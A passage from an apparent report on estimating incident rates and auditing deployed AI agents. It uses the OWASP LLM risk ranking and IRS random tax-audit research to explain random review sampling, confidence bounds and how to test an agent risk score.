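Two risks ranked very differently in the expert vote than they did by incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software act on, was near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. In the final list, prompt injection is first and misinformation is seventh.

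OWASP's explanation for the first gap is that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection were less dangerous than experts believe, or if companies kept successful attacks quiet.

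The evidence is more encouraging for access and autonomy. Excessive agency, which OWASP attributes to giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third, and Invicti reports that the vote matched the incidents on this risk. This gives some support for ranking agents by these two factors. But the list ranks kinds of risk, so it doesn't show which of two agents with broad permissions is more likely to fail.

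Calculating an incident rate requires the number of deployments as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a database holds 60 incidents with coding agents and 6 with payment agents. If there are 30,000 coding agents and 300 payment agents, the rates are 0.2% and 2%, so payment agents are ten times as risky even though coding agents have ten times as many incidents. There is no public count of deployments by type.

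How safe a group of agents looks also depends on the denominator. The Pentagon's first 103,000 agents had run about 11 sessions each, so they would look far safer compared with heavily used agents if incidents were counted per agent rather than per session. An organisation with a good register and usage logs can calculate both rates for its own agents, but it will usually have too few serious incidents to compare types of agent. Several organisations could pool their figures if they used the same names for shared parts, such as model versions and tool servers, and reported how many deployments used each part as well as how many failed.

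### What random tax audits make possible

An organisation can get around selective labels by choosing some reviews at random. Besides auditing suspicious tax returns, the IRS has audited about 15,000 returns a year drawn at random from groups defined by income and tax credits (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). Examiners go through these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the main score it uses to pick suspicious returns. It doesn't train that score on the audits of suspicious returns, which prevents the feedback loop.

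Researchers can also use the random audits to test other ways of choosing returns, as the study of racial disparity did. Henderson and colleagues treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as a whole population, with the correct tax known for each one. Each year, a simulated tax agency chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, learned the results a year late, and then estimated the average unpaid tax across all the returns.

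| How the agency chose | Tax recovered | Audits that found almost nothing | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% at random, the rest by highest predicted amount | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

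Bias is how far the estimate was off on average over 20 runs, and spread is how much it varied from run to run. Making a tenth of the audits random cut the bias by more than half. It also reduced the tax recovered by about 5%, which is within the margin of error.

In the weighted lottery, riskier returns are more likely to be selected, but others still can be. The agency then weights each result by how unlikely the selection was, so a return with a 50% chance stands for two returns and one with a 2% chance stands for 50. This removes nearly all the bias, but a few unlikely selections can change the estimate a lot. A team with only 100 reviews a year would probably do better with the simpler method of choosing a fixed number of its cases at random.

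These results are also evidence against the worst fears about feedback. Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money, even over nine years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's own errors and the changing mix of returns made the audited returns varied enough for it to keep learning. The model also had a good start, because all the simulated agencies chose returns at random for the first two years. They warn that the method may do less well with a larger population and budget. In their data, the main problem with having no random audits was inaccurate estimates for the returns that nobody audited.

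### What 60 clean reviews show

Suppose reviewers choose 60 of the 900 low-scoring agents at random and find no serious faults. If a share *p* of those agents had faults, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 reviews the limit is about 5%, so the organisation can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 45 of its 900 low-scoring agents have a serious fault, though there could still be that many.

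The rule assumes that a review always finds a fault if there is one. If reviewers find only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 10%. It also covers only agents on the register, and only until they change.

The rule doesn't help with rare disasters. Showing that fewer than one agent in 1,000 has a given fault would take about 3,000 clean reviews, more than three times the number of agents in the example. For faults that rare and serious, it makes more sense to limit what every agent can do.

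### A fixed-budget test of an agent score

An organisation that picks some agents for review at random can also test its risk score. Martinuz and Ceravolo's comparison of EPSS and CVSS is a useful model because it sets out a checklist covering the decision date, the population, the budget, the handling of ties and the outcome. A similar test for agents might go as follows.

1. Choose a date, list every deployment on the register, and save its scores as they stand that day.
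2. Choose a simple rival, such as ranking by effective access alone, and write down how each method will break ties.
3. Give both methods the same budget. Martinuz and Ceravolo used equal numbers of flaws, but agent reviews vary so much in length that equal hours would be fairer.
4. Define a serious fault before anyone starts.
5. Review the agents that either method selects and a random sample of the rest, in mixed order, without telling reviewers why each agent is there.

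Suppose the score selects 100 of 1,000 agents and reviewers find serious faults in 20 of them. Reviewers also check 60 of the other 900 at random and find serious faults in 3, or 5%, which suggests that about 45 of the 900 are faulty. The score's efficiency is then 20%, four times the rate among the rest, and its coverage is 20 out of an estimated 65 faulty agents, or about 31%.

The coverage figure is very rough. With 3 faults in 60 reviews, the true fault rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, which puts coverage between 14% and 68%. Checking 240 agents and finding 12 with faults would narrow the coverage range to about 21% to 46%. Even the 60-review test would rule out the useless score in the earlier example, where a fifth of the unselected agents had faults.

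Comparing two scores is harder, because only the agents they disagree on provide evidence about which is better. Suppose the new score finds nine faulty agents that the rival misses, and the rival finds three that the new score misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in seven. In that case, the organisation should probably keep whichever method is cheaper to run and test again the next year.

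Counting faults can favour a score that finds many small ones, as in the tax example, so reviewers should also estimate the harm each fault could cause and compare the total for each score.

Later incidents would be a better outcome to check scores against, but reviews can prevent them. If reviewers fix an agent's fault, the agent causes no incident, and the high score that led to the review looks like a false alarm. To get round this, an organisation could choose at random which of several similar agents to review this quarter and which to review next quarter, much as OSHA's programme chose some workplaces at random. Comparing the two groups would show how much harm the reviews prevent. It would be wrong to make an agent with a known serious fault wait, and most organisations would have too few incidents in a quarter to see a difference. They could instead count smaller events, such as actions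 that staff had to reverse or that an access control blocked.

### What random reviews cost

Random reviews spend scarce time on agents that are probably fine, but a team can set aside a few reviews for them and miss few extra faults. In the example above, a review finds a fault 20% of the time for a selected agent and 5% of the time for a random one. A team that sets aside 10 of its 100 reviews gives up the 10 lowest-ranked agents it would otherwise have reviewed, which are less likely to have faults than the average selected agent. If those 10 would have yielded one fault and 10 random reviews yield half a fault on average, the team finds half a fault fewer a year.

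The team learns little from ten reviews a year, because reaching 60 would take six years and most of the agents would have changed by then. It would be better to do all 60 in one year and repeat the exercise after major changes, or to pool results with similar organisations that use the same definition of a fault. At two working days each, 60 reviews take 120 days, or just over half of one person's working year. A quick permissions audit of each agent would take much less time, but a clean result would then apply only to faults such an audit can find.

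Random tax audits have drawn criticism for burdening honest taxpayers, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to cut their number. Random reviews of agents place a lighter burden on the agents' owners. For an organisation with thousands of agents, reviewing a one-off random sample of 60 seems well worth half a year of someone's time, since otherwise it has no direct evidence about the agents that score too low to be reviewed. A company with 40 agents doesn't need a sample, because it can review all of them in less time.
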